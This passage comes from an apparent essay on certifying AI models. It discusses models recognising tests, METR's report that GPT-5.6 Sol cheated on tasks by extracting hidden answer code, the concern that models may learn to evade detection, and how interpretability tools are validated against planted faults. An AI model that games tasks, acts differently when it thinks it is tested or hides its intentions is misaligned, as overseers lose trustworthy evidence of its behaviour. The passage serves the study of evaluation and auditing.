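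The texts suggested that Claude recognised a test in 16 per cent of runs of another simulation, which checks whether the model destroys files while coding, and on 26 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark. In real conversations with users who had agreed to share their data for training, the figure was below 1 per cent. If the tool produced such remarks at random, the rates should have been similar in tests and in use. The difference suggests that the tool responds to something that sets tests apart, although that might be the artificial look of the scenarios and not the model recognising a test.

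A tester can use these percentages to estimate how much evidence she would lose by discarding recognised tests, though they don't show that recognising a test changed what Claude did. Suppose a model completes 3,000 coding tasks without destroying anything, which gives an upper bound of 1 error in 1,000. If it recognised 16 per cent of the tasks as tests, the tester could discard those 480. The remaining 2,520 would give a bound of about 1 in 840, which is only slightly weaker.

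However, this works only if the tool finds every test the model recognised and the discarded tasks are similar to the ones kept. The scenarios that matter most, such as a chance to blackmail somebody, rarely occur in real use, so they may be the easiest to recognise. If the model recognises all 100 of the tester's most serious scenarios as tests, she has no usable evidence of how it behaves in serious situations, however many ordinary tasks it has passed. She could draw more tests from records of real use, but those records will contain few such situations.

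Test recognition is therefore one of the better arguments for internal evidence. A tester can't tell from knowledge of the target whether a model has recognised a test, or from the model's outputs if they don't mention it. Knowledge of the training could help a tester suspect it, for instance if the training data describes the test.

### One record, three scores

Sometimes a certifier can't interpret an indicator without knowing what the model did. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR found that the model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected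 answer.

METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

- If a cheating run counts as a failure, which is METR's usual rule, the horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5 to 40 hours.
- If METR discards the cheating runs, it is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.
- If a cheating run counts as a success, it is more than 270 hours.

A small example shows why the scoring rule can matter so much. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 20 hours. It solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 57 per cent (4 out of 7) if the cheating runs are excluded, and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. Its time horizon is therefore shorter than 20 hours under the first rule and longer under the other two.

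A certifier who saw only which tasks the model had passed would have had no reason to doubt the highest figure. METR had reason to doubt that figure because it examined how the model had reached its answers, and OpenAI had given it access to the model's full written reasoning. The written reasoning provides more information than a record of right and wrong answers, but reading it isn't knowledge of the mechanism, since nobody had to examine the weights. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It instead concluded from other benchmark scores provided by OpenAI and from the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones.

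METR also explains why the same observation can mean different things depending on how developers trained a model. It found the model's visible misconduct partly reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. OpenAI had avoided training the model on its written reasoning, so the model was under less pressure to conceal its intentions there. If later models showed much less misconduct, METR might become more concerned, because the models could have learned to evade detection instead of to behave well. According to METR, evaluators who only test a finished model before release can't rule this out. They would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to learn about the training, and that access depends on the developer. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post, and although METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, it warns readers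 not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Validating the tools

Critics who want certifiers to look inside a model have to explain how certifiers can tell that they have read it correctly. The natural language autoencoder consists of two large networks, and nobody can follow how it turns an activation into a sentence. Anthropic justifies trusting it by how well the second network can reconstruct the activation from the text and by the tool's success in the auditing game. These are external indicators of the kind that Durán lists, so anyone who relies on the tool to learn about a model's mechanism has already accepted a form of computational reliabilism about the tool. Durán and Jongsma's objection to explanation tools also applies to the autoencoder.

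The critics can answer that some internal methods don't depend on another trained network. A gradient, for instance, measures how much a model's output changes when its input changes slightly, which follows from calculus. In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, only methods in this family, which includes relevance patching, reliably improved predictions. But researchers needed planted rules to show that these methods identify what a model uses and that others don't.

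Zhong and colleagues also found out why the other tools failed. In 80 of the car-buying models, they compared the importance each tool gave to five of the features. Whether a feature was part of the hidden rule accounted for about 56 per cent of the variation in scores from relevance patching, but only about 2 per cent in scores from the logit lens, which translates a network's intermediate states into words. Which feature was being scored accounted for 47 per cent of the variation in the logit lens scores, so the tool might rate colour as important whether or not the model used it to decide. Signals from sparse autoencoders did no better than chance at identifying the features in the rule. An automated search that tried 78 variations over about a day improved on relevance patching by only one or two percentage points.

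Other tools fail by producing false evidence. Adjusting activations to make a model honest reduced the auditors' success in AuditBench because the adjusted models often confessed to faults they didn't have. Natural language autoencoders can invent details. In one case, the text wrongly described a conversation as containing the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". People can catch such mistakes by reading the conversation, but Anthropic notes that claims about a model's internal reasoning are harder to check. Reconstructing an activation well from the text shows that the text as a whole carries information about the activation, but not that each sentence is true. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by independent methods.

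Experts also disagree about how useful some tools are. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that activation oracles have not clearly helped auditing agents. In AuditBench, however, they were one of the two strongest internal tools and beat chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

Planted faults are an imperfect way to validate tools. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results can vary significantly with how researchers trained the test models, and that it is unclear whether a tool that finds planted behaviours will also find natural ones. AuditBench supports the first warning, since the same internal tools helped on some models and did harm on others. Sheshadri and colleagues add that the narrow training used to plant behaviours changes a small part of a network in ways that people can read fairly easily, so planted behaviours may be easier to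 find than those that arise by accident. The extrapolator's circle therefore applies to tools as well as models, because a certifier cannot judge how much a tool's record is worth without asking how researchers made the models in that record and whether her own model resembles them.

Auditors can benefit from access to a model's weights without understanding them. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that reveals hidden behaviours by lightly retraining a model on a small, fixed set of prompts and responses. The auditor doesn't have to know what triggers the behaviours or read the weights. So far the method has worked only in controlled settings, and nobody has compared it with other ways of auditing.

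Evidence about faults that nobody planted is still scarce, but Anthropic gives one example. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and natural language autoencoders helped researchers find the training data that caused it. Like the heat maps for the COVID-19 networks, the autoencoders showed researchers where to look, and the researchers could then check the explanation against the data.
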